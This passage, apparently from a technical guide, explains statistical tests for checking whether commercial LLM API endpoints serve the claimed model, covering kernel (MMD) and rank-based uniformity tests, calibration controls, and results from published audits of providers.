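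To find the right template, Gao and colleagues compared the number of tokens in their formatted prompts with the number each API reported. The counts matched except for Llama 3.1, whose default template adds the current date. The older Llama 3 template gave matching counts, so they used it for the Llama 3.1 reference. By October 2024, Together AI had switched to the template with the date, so the reference from that summer would no longer have been right for its endpoint. Testers should therefore repeat this check on the day they collect data. Matching counts are good evidence of a matching template, but two different texts can have the same number of tokens.

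If the reference is a trusted endpoint instead of a local copy, as in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the tester pays for every reference response and must assume that the endpoint does not change during the test.

### Listing the allowed configurations

An allowed configuration is a complete set of choices, such as 16-bit weights on vLLM at temperature 1 with no system prompt. To decide whether to allow a configuration, the tester can ask whether she would accept it if the provider disclosed it. The answer depends on the purpose of the test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* looks for gateways that profit by serving a cheaper model. It does not count changes in temperature, other decoding settings or reasoning effort as violations, because they bring no extra profit to a gateway that bills by the token. Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, assume an agreed specification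 that covers temperature.

The list makes the null hypothesis composite, meaning that the endpoint's output distribution equals that of at least one allowed configuration. Suppose the reference answers "heads" 50% of the time, but 60% of the time with a system prompt that the tester considers acceptable. If she knows only the first figure, she might send 100 requests and flag the endpoint at 59 or more heads, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.4% when there is no system prompt. She would then have a 62% chance of flagging an honest provider that uses the system prompt.

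To avoid this, she can compare the endpoint with each allowed configuration separately and flag it only if every comparison rejects. Gao and colleagues did this with two configurations, 32-bit and 16-bit weights. Suppose the endpoint serves the 32-bit weights. Let p₁ be the p-value from the comparison with the 32-bit reference, p₂ the p-value from the comparison with the 16-bit one, and α the intended false-alarm rate. Then

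Pr(p₁ < α and p₂ < α) ≤ Pr(p₁ < α) ≤ α

The probability that two events both happen is at most the probability of either one. The same argument applies if the endpoint serves the 16-bit weights, and it holds for any number of configurations, whether or not the comparisons are independent.

To reject the null hypothesis that the endpoint matches at least one allowed configuration, an auditor needs evidence against every one of them. This principle comes from quality control. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered an upholstery fabric that must meet separate standards for strength, colorfastness and fire resistance. The buyer's null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard, so rejecting it takes evidence against each possible failure. If the buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only when it passes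 every test, the chance of accepting a substandard fabric is at most 5%.

The tester flags the endpoint only if every comparison rejects, so she can run each one at the full 5% level. She needs a correction only when a single rejection is enough to flag the endpoint. Gao and colleagues' audit included both cases. They tested the 8-billion-parameter models on three sets of prompts and flagged an endpoint if it failed on any of them, so they divided the 1% level by three for that combined verdict.

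*API-TAIL* handles the composite null with a single score, the number of unusual responses in a batch. For each allowed configuration, the tester simulates many audits of an honest endpoint and records the 95th percentile of the score. The largest of these percentiles becomes the threshold. An honest endpoint exceeds this threshold at most 5% of the time, because the threshold is at least as high as the 95th percentile for the endpoint's own configuration. In the coin example, the 95th percentiles are 58 and 68 heads, so the tester flags the endpoint at 69 or more. The false-alarm rate is 4.0% with the system prompt and almost zero without it. If every comparison uses the same score, as here, this rule is equivalent to Gao and colleagues', because a score exceeds every configuration's threshold exactly when it exceeds the largest.

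Neither rule protects an honest provider whose configuration is missing from the list. When TokenRhythm left repetition and presence penalties off its list, the false-alarm rate for one model developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%.

Allowing more configurations lowers the test's power. If a substitute answers "heads" 70% of the time, the threshold of 59 catches it in 99% of tests, but the threshold of 69 catches it in only 63%. Gao and colleagues' test flagged a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia passages 38% of the time with one allowed configuration, but only 9% of the time in their audit with two. Part of that drop comes from the audit's stricter significance level, which was 1% instead of 5%. *API-TAIL* reports that two older tests lost all their power to detect 10% substitution when recalibrated on a broad list.

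Berger's analysis shows that the false-alarm rate comes close to the full 5% when the endpoint serves one configuration and the others are so different that their comparisons almost always reject. If the configurations are similar, the rate is below 5%, so the rule is stricter than necessary and the test loses power. The tester can drop configurations that behave almost exactly like others on the list, provided her simulations confirm that the false-alarm rate stays acceptable.

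### When the wording itself may vary

A composite null can also cover different wordings of a prompt. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great. The answer was yes 87.0% of the time when the prompt used "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time when it used "R.A. Fisher". With enough samples, any ordinary test will detect this difference, though hardly any user would care about it. Acharyya and colleagues call such a difference statistically significant but not operationally significant.

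Their solution is to draw m acceptable wordings and collect r responses to each. If p̂_j is the share of yes answers to wording j, and p̂′ the share for the prompt under test, the test statistic is the distance to the nearest wording:

T = min_j |p̂_j − p̂′|

The test rejects if T exceeds a threshold ε. Too few wordings may leave gaps in the range of acceptable answers, and an acceptable prompt that falls into a gap causes a false alarm. If the true probabilities were known exactly and spread evenly between a and b, m would have to be at least log α / log(1 − ε/(b − a)). For a range of 40% to 60%, an ε of 5 points and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the minimum is nine wordings. But each extra wording adds another estimate that may be close to p̂′ by chance, so for a fixed r the test's power falls as m grows.

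The method needs a lot of data. In one example, it used 26 wordings with about 192,000 responses each, and the whole experiment took 100 hours on an H100 GPU. A tester can usually avoid the problem by sending exactly the same words to the endpoint and the reference, but she may need this kind of null if she cannot tell what text reaches the model, for example because the provider adds a date or an extra space.

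### Choosing prompts, settings and response length

The prompts can be ordinary requests or probes designed to bring out differences between models. *KBF* (2026), for example, builds its probes around the limits of what a model knows. A good probe gives more information per request, but ordinary requests show what customers actually receive and are harder for a provider to recognize and send to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses natural prompts but notes that a provider who knew the method could still reroute those likely to give unusual scores to the genuine model. It did not test against such a provider.

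A tester who depends on an endpoint for one task should include prompts from that task, because results on other text may not apply to it. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, the test flagged an 8-bit copy 100% of the time on French Wikipedia passages, 32% on coding problems and 11% on English passages. They found no simple rule for predicting which tasks work best. Creative tasks were not consistently harder than constrained ones, and mixed prompts were not consistently harder than similar ones. Using more prompts raised the test's power, as long as the number of samples grew in proportion.

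In one audit of commercial endpoints, Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B failed 4% of the tests on Wikipedia passages but all of the tests on coding problems. The coding responses were also longer, up to 250 tokens compared with 50, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

Longer responses give a test more chances to detect a substitute model, but they also make two responses from the same model more likely to differ. As length increases, a test that looks for exact repeats soon finds none, while one that scores each token can use the extra text. The endpoint and the reference must have the same length limit, or the test may detect only the difference in limits.

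Decoding settings involve a similar choice. In its controlled protocol, *API-TAIL* fixes the temperature at 0.5, turns off reasoning and allows 30 tokens. Its other protocol leaves sampling at the provider's defaults and allows 400 tokens, as a typical user might. Fixed settings make the comparison cleaner and the list of allowed configurations shorter. Default settings are better for testing the service customers normally receive, but the tester's list must then cover every default she considers acceptable.

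### Collecting responses fairly

According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the service by default picks a provider at random for each request, with weights that depend on price, speed and reliability. Follow-up requests in a conversation stay with one provider while its prompt cache is in use. To test a single provider, the tester can name it in the `only` field and set `allow_fallbacks` to false. Listing it under `order` is not enough, because fallbacks are on by default. *KBF* fixed the provider and disabled fallbacks when it recorded its references. A verdict reached with a fixed provider applies only to that provider. To learn what an ordinary user of the router receives, the tester would have to leave routing on and accept a mixture of configurations.

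The timing of the queries can also bias the comparison. If a tester collects all the reference responses from a trusted endpoint on Monday and the others on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like a difference between the two endpoints. She should alternate between them and shuffle the prompts. A local reference doesn't change between days, but the endpoint still might, so a short collection period is better. Gao and colleagues aimed to finish querying each API within 24 hours, but rate limits and failed requests spread some collections over several days. For one of Groq's endpoints, the query dates run from August 1 to August 26.

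They also requested one completion per call. At the time of their audit, Fireworks disclosed semantic caching, which can return a stored answer to a prompt with a similar meaning. Adding a random string to the prompt may not prevent this. Using many different prompts, with one response to each, is safer if the test allows it.

For every call, the tester should save:

- the complete request and the unedited response
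- the time, the provider and the model name returned
- the system fingerprint, if there is one
- the counts of prompt, response, reasoning and cached tokens
- the reason the response ended
- any errors and retries

She should also decide in advance how to treat refusals, empty responses and timeouts. If the endpoint fails mostly on long answers, dropping the failures will make its responses look shorter than they are. TokenRhythm obtained at least 99% of the responses it requested from every source, so any such bias would be small.

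### Checking that the endpoint obeys its settings

OpenRouter says that, by default, it may send a request to a provider that doesn't support all of its parameters, and the provider will ignore the ones it doesn't support. Setting `require_parameters` to true excludes these providers. An ignored temperature setting can easily cause a false alarm. When Gao and colleagues compared three models at temperature 1 with the same models at 0.5 or 1.5, their test flagged the difference at least 97% of the time.

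TokenRhythm tested whether endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. It sent 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1, looked at the first 16 tokens of the responses, and applied Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, at the 5% level. Six of the 36 endpoints it classified appeared to ignore the setting, and it did not count them among the ordinary endpoints used to measure false alarms.

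A tester could run a similar probe by sending each prompt twice at each temperature and counting the prompts whose two responses start with the same 16 tokens. If 18 of 20 pairs match at temperature 0 and 6 match at temperature 1, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, and the endpoint clearly responds to the setting. With 13 and 9 matches, the p-value is 0.34. The endpoint may be ignoring the setting, but it's also possible that the prompts produce responses with predictable openings or that 20 prompts are too few. Running the same probe on the reference would show whether the probe can detect a temperature change there.

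Passing shows only that the temperature setting has some effect, since an endpoint that turns a requested temperature of 1 into 0.7 would probably pass too. If an endpoint fails, the tester can add its likely default settings to the allowed configurations or exclude the endpoint from the test.

### Running controls

Before judging the endpoint, the tester should run the whole procedure on cases where she knows the answer. To measure false alarms, she can put the reference behind her own API, on different hardware, and compare it with the original reference. Sending the requests through the same client also exposes mistakes in formatting or length limits. When Gao and colleagues compared eight models with themselves at the 5% level, the test rejected 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended rate.

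Suppose she makes 20 such comparisons at the 5% level, each with fresh samples on both sides. She should expect about one rejection. The chance of three or more is 7.5%, so three would not be alarming. The chance of five or more is

1 − Σ_{k=0}^{4} C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k) ≈ 0.003

If she sees five rejections, the test is almost certainly miscalibrated, and she should not use it on the endpoint until she has found the cause. She can narrow it down by comparing the reference with itself on the same hardware. If the rejections disappear, the test is detecting differences between machines, and she can add the second machine to the allowed configurations. If they persist, the samples may not be independent, or the code may treat the two sets of samples differently.

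Twenty comparisons reveal only serious faults. A test with an actual false-alarm rate of 10%, twice the intended rate, would produce five or more rejections only 4% of the time. Local responses are easy to generate, so she can collect a large pool and draw hundreds of simulated tests from it, as Gao and colleagues did with 15,000 responses per prompt from the 32-bit models.

The tester should also check that each allowed configuration works properly. On Gao and colleagues' 20 coding problems, the 32-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 67% and the 16-bit version 39%. Rounding alone would not normally cause such a large gap, so a tester who saw it should examine her setup. If she allows a faulty configuration, endpoints with the same fault will pass the test.

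To measure the test's power, the tester serves a known substitute in place of the reference and counts how often the test flags it. The substitute should be one that a provider would plausibly use. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the test always flagged a model from a different family. But when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger and more expensive model, the test flagged it only 53% of the time. A tester whose only control was a model from another family would greatly overestimate her chances of catching this substitution. If the power is too low, the tester can increase the sample size before the real test begins.

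### Reporting a test that does not reject

The power figures belong in the report next to the verdict because they show which substitutions a passing result makes unlikely. For their audit, Gao and colleagues measured how often the test would flag various versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They used an average of ten responses per prompt, a 1% significance level, and the 16-bit and 32-bit weights as allowed configurations. One of the altered versions used watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the word choice so that the provider can later recognize its own text.

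| Version served | Wikipedia passages | Coding problems | Chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights | 0% | 45% | 3% |
| Watermarked | 0% | 85% | 38% |
| 16-bit weights (allowed) | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 32-bit weights (allowed) | 0% | 10% | 4% |

An endpoint that passes on the Wikipedia passages is very unlikely to be serving these 4-bit weights, but passing doesn't show whether it is serving the 8-bit ones. Together AI's endpoints passed every test in the audit even though the company disclosed that it used quantization. The 10% figure for the 32-bit weights on coding problems is well above the intended 1%. Gao and colleagues reduced the risk of false alarms by flagging an endpoint only if it failed at least half of ten repeated tests.

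After running the Wikipedia test, a tester could report: "With 250 responses to 25 prompts and an intended false-alarm rate of 1%, we found no difference from the 16-bit or 32-bit reference. In simulations, the same test always flagged our 4-bit copy but never our 8-bit copy." She should add the date, provider and settings, since the result applies only to them.

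## Comparing text samples with kernel and rank tests

When an endpoint returns only text, a tester can choose between two well-studied statistical tests. Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues used for their 2024 audit, measures how closely the endpoint's responses resemble the reference model's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents the rank-based uniformity test, which uses the reference model to score every response and then compares the scores. Both tests assume that the endpoint and the reference use the same decoding settings.

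### Measuring the distance between two sets of responses

If an endpoint serves the reference model, its responses should resemble the reference's responses as much as those resemble one another. Model Equality Testing measures this with a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two responses. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two independent responses from the reference, q and q′ are two from the endpoint, and all four answer the same prompt. E is the average over possible responses. The first two terms measure similarity within each source, and the third measures similarity between the sources. If the distributions are equal, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With several prompts, the test averages the MMD over them.

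Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. They call it the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ. For one-word responses, it gives 1 if the words match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference and the endpoint each answer "heads" or "tails", and the reference answers "heads" half the time while the endpoint does so 70% of the time. The probability of a match is 0.5 for two reference responses, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for two endpoint responses, and 0.5 for one response from each. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

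For longer responses, the MMD with this kernel works out to

MMD = Σ_i Σ_v [P_i(v) − Q_i(v)]²

where P_i(v) and Q_i(v) are the probabilities that the reference and the endpoint have token v at position i. The test therefore compares token frequencies one position at a time and ignores which tokens occur together. Suppose the reference answers "red car" or "blue van" with equal probability, and a substitute answers "red van" or "blue car". Each word is equally common at its position in both models, so the MMD is zero, and no number of samples would reveal the substitute.

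Some kernels can detect any difference if the sample is large enough. The simplest of them, the one-hot kernel, gives 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise. But long responses are rarely identical, so small samples contain almost no matches. In one comparison on Wikipedia passages, the one-hot kernel flagged a 4-bit copy 5% of the time, while the Hamming kernel flagged it 93% of the time. The gap was smaller on coding problems (77% and 100%), probably because models repeat short pieces of code more often than prose.

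### From a distance to a p-value

A tester can only estimate the MMD from the responses she has, so the estimate will differ from zero by chance even when the two models match. She can use a permutation test to find out whether it is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose she sends one prompt twice to each source. The reference returns ABCD and ABCE, and the endpoint returns ABFG and AHFG, where each letter is a token. The two reference responses match at three positions, and so do the two endpoint responses. The four pairs that take one response from each source match at 2, 1, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.5. The estimated MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3.

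If one model wrote all four responses, chance alone determined which two came from the reference and which two from the endpoint. The tester can therefore split the responses into two pairs in every possible way and recalculate the statistic for each split.

| First pair | Second pair | Matches within pairs | Average matches across pairs | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, ABCE | ABFG, AHFG | 3 and 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
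| ABCD, ABFG | ABCE, AHFG | 2 and 1 | 2.25 | −1.5 |
| ABCD, AHFG | ABCE, ABFG | 1 and 2 | 2.25 | −1.5 |

The p-value is the share of splits with a statistic at least as large as the observed one. The actual split gives the largest statistic of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. This is far from significant, but it is the lowest p-value possible with two responses per source. Four responses per source allow 35 splits and a p-value as low as 2.9%, so a test at the 5% level with a single prompt needs at least four responses per source.

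With ten responses per source, a single prompt already has 92,378 possible splits, so in practice software tries a random selection, often 500 or 1,000. The tester should include the observed split in this selection, because the p-value could otherwise be zero. If she sends every prompt a fixed number of times, she should shuffle responses only within each prompt, so that every shuffled set has the same mix of prompts.

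Instead of shuffling, the tester can simulate the null hypothesis. She repeatedly draws two sets of responses from the reference, calculates the statistic for each pair, and counts how often it is at least as large as the value she observed for the endpoint. Gao and colleagues used this method, with 1,000 simulated pairs, for their main experiments. Simulation requires many more reference responses than shuffling, but the tester can reuse the results for every endpoint that claims to serve the same model. In a smaller check on two models, shuffling gave similar power.

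### How much the kernel test detects

Gao and colleagues first ran the test on models they had altered themselves. Each prompt asked the model to continue a 100-character Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. They used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 responses per prompt and 50 tokens per response, at a temperature of 1. Across five models and four alterations, the test's median power at the 5% level was 77.4%.

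That median covers very different results. The following table shows how often the test distinguished altered versions of eight models from the 32-bit originals.

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
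| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 75% |

The test would miss even a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B in seven out of eight audits. Its power to detect the same kind of 8-bit copy was 79% for one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 8% for another. Because power varies this much, a tester has to measure it for her own model.

The test was also weak at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, and its power rose only slowly as the sample grew. Other tests that Gao and colleagues tried reached full power on this comparison with enough samples. This suggests that the two precisions differ partly in ways the Hamming kernel does not measure, such as which tokens occur together. The weakness matters little in most audits, because testers usually accept both precisions.

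Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, was easier to detect. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned for one pass over 1,000 examples, the test distinguished it from the original more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

These figures come from comparing tokens, but APIs often return only decoded text, and different models divide text into tokens differently, so the tester may have to compare characters instead. Changing one word can then misalign everything after it. For example, "a car is" and "the car is" match at every token after the first, but in a character comparison the rest of the second phrase is shifted two places to the right, and most of the matches disappear. When Gao and colleagues switched from tokens to characters, the test's power fell from 93% to 38% against the 4-bit copy of Llama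 3 8B and from 79% to 30% against the 8-bit copy. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 10 to 50 raised it to 100% and 96%, respectively.

A kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another, allows for such shifts. But the version Gao and colleagues tried did worse, flagging the 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B only 15% of the time even when they compared tokens. It sets the similarity of two responses to e^(−d), where d is the edit distance, so responses ten edits apart have a similarity of about 0.00005. Like the one-hot kernel, it therefore depends on finding almost identical responses.

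Cai and colleagues argue that the kernel test misses the substitution a provider is most likely to make, an 8-bit copy of the model. They tested it on such copies, again with 25 Wikipedia passages and 50-token responses. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it wrongly flags endpoints that serve the reference model. It did better on 70-billion-parameter models, but its power there also fell to about 5% when only 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit copy.

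Gao and colleagues' own figures support much of this criticism. In their character comparisons, the test flagged the 8-bit copy of Mistral 7B 15% of the time and the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B 7% of the time. More samples can fix this for some models, as the experiment with 50 responses per prompt showed for Llama 3 8B. But the test has much lower power for Llama 3.1 8B to begin with, and may need far larger samples.

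### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints, comparing characters because some providers returned only text. They flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. They flagged none from Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Replicate or Together AI.

Most of the verdicts were clear. Perplexity's endpoints, for example, failed every repetition of the test on every set of prompts. Amazon's Llama 3 70B endpoint failed 58% of the repetitions in the combined analysis, just over the 50% limit. But the figure is 32% in the separate results for the Wikipedia passages, even though the audit used no other prompts for that model. This endpoint is better counted as uncertain.

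Gao and colleagues conclude that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B produced less varied text than the original. In one example, three continuations of a passage about a book of interviews all named the same publisher and year, while the reference's continuations varied more. A lower temperature would have this effect, and different weights could too. The estimated MMD between this endpoint and the reference was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A distance of that size shows that users received very different text, but it does not identify the cause or measure the loss of quality.

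The audit was cheap. Responses from the most expensive endpoint cost $0.14 for the Wikipedia passages, $0.83 for the coding problems and $0.93 for the chat requests. All three sets together cost less than two cents from the cheapest endpoint. Collecting 50 responses per prompt would greatly improve the chance of detecting quantized copies, and Gao and colleagues estimate that each audit would still cost less than $5.

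These results are now dated. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints during the audit, and the other companies have had two years to change theirs. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed. The team disclosed this in the paper and did not share its results with any provider before publication.

The method has stayed in use, partly because it also works for closed models when the tester has a trusted endpoint. *Real Money, Fake Models* applied it at the 5% level to eight model configurations from three unofficial resellers, using responses from the official endpoints as the reference. The test flagged the models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. A separate fingerprinting method had also found that both deviated from the official models.

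### The rank-based uniformity test

A tester with the reference weights can also use the probabilities the reference model assigns to the endpoint's tokens. Gao and colleagues tried several tests based on these probabilities. The best of them beat the kernel test with fewer than 1,000 samples but did worse with more, possibly because the researchers had to approximate the test statistics. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the reference model only to rank responses.

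The test has four steps:

1. Send each of n prompts to the endpoint once, and generate m responses to each prompt with the reference model. Zhu and colleagues set both n and m to 100.
2. Score every response with the reference model.
3. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's score falls among the m reference scores, as a number between 0 and 1.
4. Test whether these n numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

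If the endpoint serves the reference model, its response to a prompt is another draw from the reference model's distribution, so its score is as likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the reference scores as in the highest tenth, whatever the prompt. A different model tends to produce too many high scores, too many low ones or too many in the middle.

The score in step 2 is the log-rank. At each position, the software ranks the vocabulary by the reference model's probabilities, with the most probable token at rank 1, and records the rank of the response's token. The response's score is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks. For example, a response whose four tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores 0.27, and one with ranks 1, 2, 1 and 8 scores 0.69. A higher score means the text is less predictable under the reference model. Zhu and colleagues compared log-rank with four other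 scores, including the log probability of the whole response, and found that log-rank was the best at separating original models from their altered versions.

Ties between scores are common, especially in short responses at low temperature. Any response made up entirely of most-probable tokens scores exactly zero, for instance. The test breaks ties at random with the formula

r = (number of lower reference scores + U × number of equal ones) / m

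where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If 62 of the 100 reference responses score lower than the endpoint's response, 10 score the same and U is 0.3, then r is 0.65. Without the random number, tied responses would pile up at one value even if the endpoint were honest. The disadvantage is that analyzing the same responses twice can give slightly different p-values, so the tester should fix the starting number for these random draws in advance.

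For step 4, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far the sorted values r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_n are from even spacing:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]²

With four prompts, evenly spaced ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Suppose the tester gets ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The differences are 0.575, 0.425, 0.275 and 0.075, and their squares add up to 0.5925. Adding 1/48 gives ω² = 0.613. The critical value at the 5% level is near 0.46, so she rejects the null hypothesis. Ranks of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 would give ω² = 0.023, and she would not reject it.

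The rejection is unsurprising, since four ranks from a matching endpoint would all be at least 0.70 less than 1% of the time. The high ranks show that the endpoint's text is unusually unpredictable under the reference model. A different model or a higher temperature could cause this.

Four requests were enough here because the ranks were extreme and each came from comparison with many local responses. Smaller changes take more prompts to detect. Zhu and colleagues show that, for large samples, the required number of prompts is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the actual distribution of ranks and an even one. A substitute that shifts the distribution half as much as another therefore takes about four times as many prompts to detect.

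The rank test can also miss some substitutions. Two different responses can have the same log-rank, so a substitute could change the text without changing the distribution of scores. The test pools the ranks from all prompts, so if a substitute writes more predictable text than the reference on half the prompts and less predictable text on the other half, the ranks may still be spread evenly overall.

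### How much the rank test detects

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They allowed each test 100 requests to the endpoint, with a temperature of 0.5 and at most 30 tokens per response. The rank test used 100 prompts once each, and the kernel test used 10 prompts 10 times each.

They simulated providers that replace a fraction of their responses, from none to all, and measured the power at each fraction. The results below are areas under the curve of power against the fraction replaced. The area would be close to 1 for a test that catches even the smallest substitutions, and about 0.05 for a useless test, which would reject 5% of the time at every fraction. An area of 0.64 means that power averages 64% across all fractions, not that the test catches a complete substitution 64% of the time.

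| Model and substitute | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test's areas for 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral are what a useless test would give. The kernel test did little better, and switching to mathematics or coding prompts did not help either test. The rank test therefore does not solve the problem that Cai and colleagues raised about 8-bit copies of smaller models. It is better than the kernel test mostly at detecting 4-bit copies. Excluding the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it beat the kernel test in six of eight comparisons on mathematics and coding prompts.

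Both tests detected larger changes easily. For hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safety training, the rank test had areas between 0.86 and 0.90, and the kernel test had areas between 0.75 and 0.82. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass over the data.

The comparison was somewhat unfavorable to the kernel test. Gao and colleagues had used 25 prompts and 250 requests, and the test loses power with fewer of both. The rank test also used 10,000 local responses in each trial. This is an advantage for a tester whose own computing is cheaper than API calls, but it means the two tests used different amounts of data.

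The extra data is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues also ran a simpler test that pooled the same log-rank scores across prompts before comparing the endpoint with the reference. On the 4-bit Gemma copy, this test's area was 0.017, compared with 0.392 for the rank test. Some prompts lead to much more predictable text than others, and this variation probably hid the effect of quantization in the pooled test. The rank test removes the variation by ranking each response only against others to the same prompt.

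### Honest deployments that fail

Zhu and colleagues then tested four endpoints from three outside companies, Nebius, Novita and Hugging Face. The reference ran on an A6000 GPU. As a control, they served the same models from their own A100 GPU. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% level in 500 trials.

| Model | Served by | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Own A100 (control) | 9.4% | 14.2% |
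| Llama 3.2 3B | Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Own A100 (control) | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Own A100 (control) | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |

Zhu and colleagues count a rate above 50% as a significant deviation. By this rule, both tests flag the two Llama endpoints and pass Gemma on Nebius. But Gemma's rates there are about five times those of the control, so a tester should follow up on such a result.

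The tests disagreed about Mistral on Hugging Face because the service left out the space at the start of each response. The Hamming kernel compares characters by position, so " the cat" and "the cat" don't match anywhere. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the kernel test's rejection rate fell from 100% to 21.1%. The missing space had little effect on the rank test, which averages its score over all the tokens in a response.

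A tester can prevent this error by removing leading and trailing spaces from both sets of responses before comparing them, and should also read a few pairs before reporting a failure. These precautions don't cover every harmless shift, because a provider's template could add a short opening phrase that misaligns the text in the same way.

Cai and colleagues raise a broader objection, that testers cannot fully trust the method. They report that the MMD between copies of the same model can be large even when a reputable provider, Together AI, serves one of them, and they blame differences in inference software. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a large distance is not itself a rejection, and Together AI's endpoints passed Gao and colleagues' audit. The company's disclosed quantization may also account for part of the distance.

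The A100 controls are better evidence for the same concern. Changing only the GPU raised the kernel test's false-alarm rate to as much as 14%, compared with the intended 5%. The rank test was less affected, but its rate for Llama rose to 9.4%. Adding a second machine to the allowed configurations reduces these false alarms, but the tester still won't know what hardware the provider uses.

Differences in decoding settings are harder to deal with. Zhu and colleagues found that the rank test detected changes in temperature and top-p more reliably than the kernel test. They consider this an advantage, since a provider that ignores the requested temperature is not delivering what the customer asked for. But it causes false alarms for a tester who accepts a range of settings. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, had the same problem with a test that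 compares answers to simple multiple-choice questions. It rejected some unchanged models after even minor changes in settings. Calibrating on a long list of allowed settings would prevent many of these false alarms, but when TokenRhythm did this in *API-TAIL*, the kernel and rank tests were the two that lost all their power to detect 10% substitution.

### Cost, access and known failures

The choice between the tests depends mainly on what the tester can access. Karvonen and colleagues note that the kernel test needs only samples from the deployed and reference models, while the rank test also needs the reference model's logits. If the model is closed, or open but too large for the tester's hardware, the tester can use only the kernel test, with a trusted endpoint as the reference.

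If she can run the reference, the rank test is usually the better first choice. It needs fewer requests, tolerates small formatting differences and is better at detecting most 4-bit copies. It also sends each prompt only once, whereas the kernel test must repeat prompts because it compares only responses to the same prompt. A provider could recognize the repetition, and a response cache could cause a false alarm by returning the same answer several times.

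API charges are small for both tests. As Zhu and colleagues ran it, the rank test uses at most 3,000 response tokens from the endpoint, and Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia test at most 12,500. The rank test also requires the tester's own machine to generate up to 300,000 tokens and score every response. Miao and colleagues criticize the cost of tests that need full-length responses, and estimate that their own test costs between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit for four models. The saving is less than a dollar for most single audits, so it matters mainly to someone who tests many endpoints or repeats the test often.

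A tester can run both tests, each at the 2.5% level if a single rejection is enough to flag the endpoint. Asking the model what it is would be simpler, but it is not an adequate substitute. Cai and colleagues tried this with four models and their 8-bit copies. The models usually named their family or developer, but they gave reliable answers to fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or precision. A system prompt claiming that the model was Llama also made this check misleading for all three of the other models.

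| | Kernel test | Rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the endpoint | About 250, with 25 prompts repeated | 100, with each prompt sent once |
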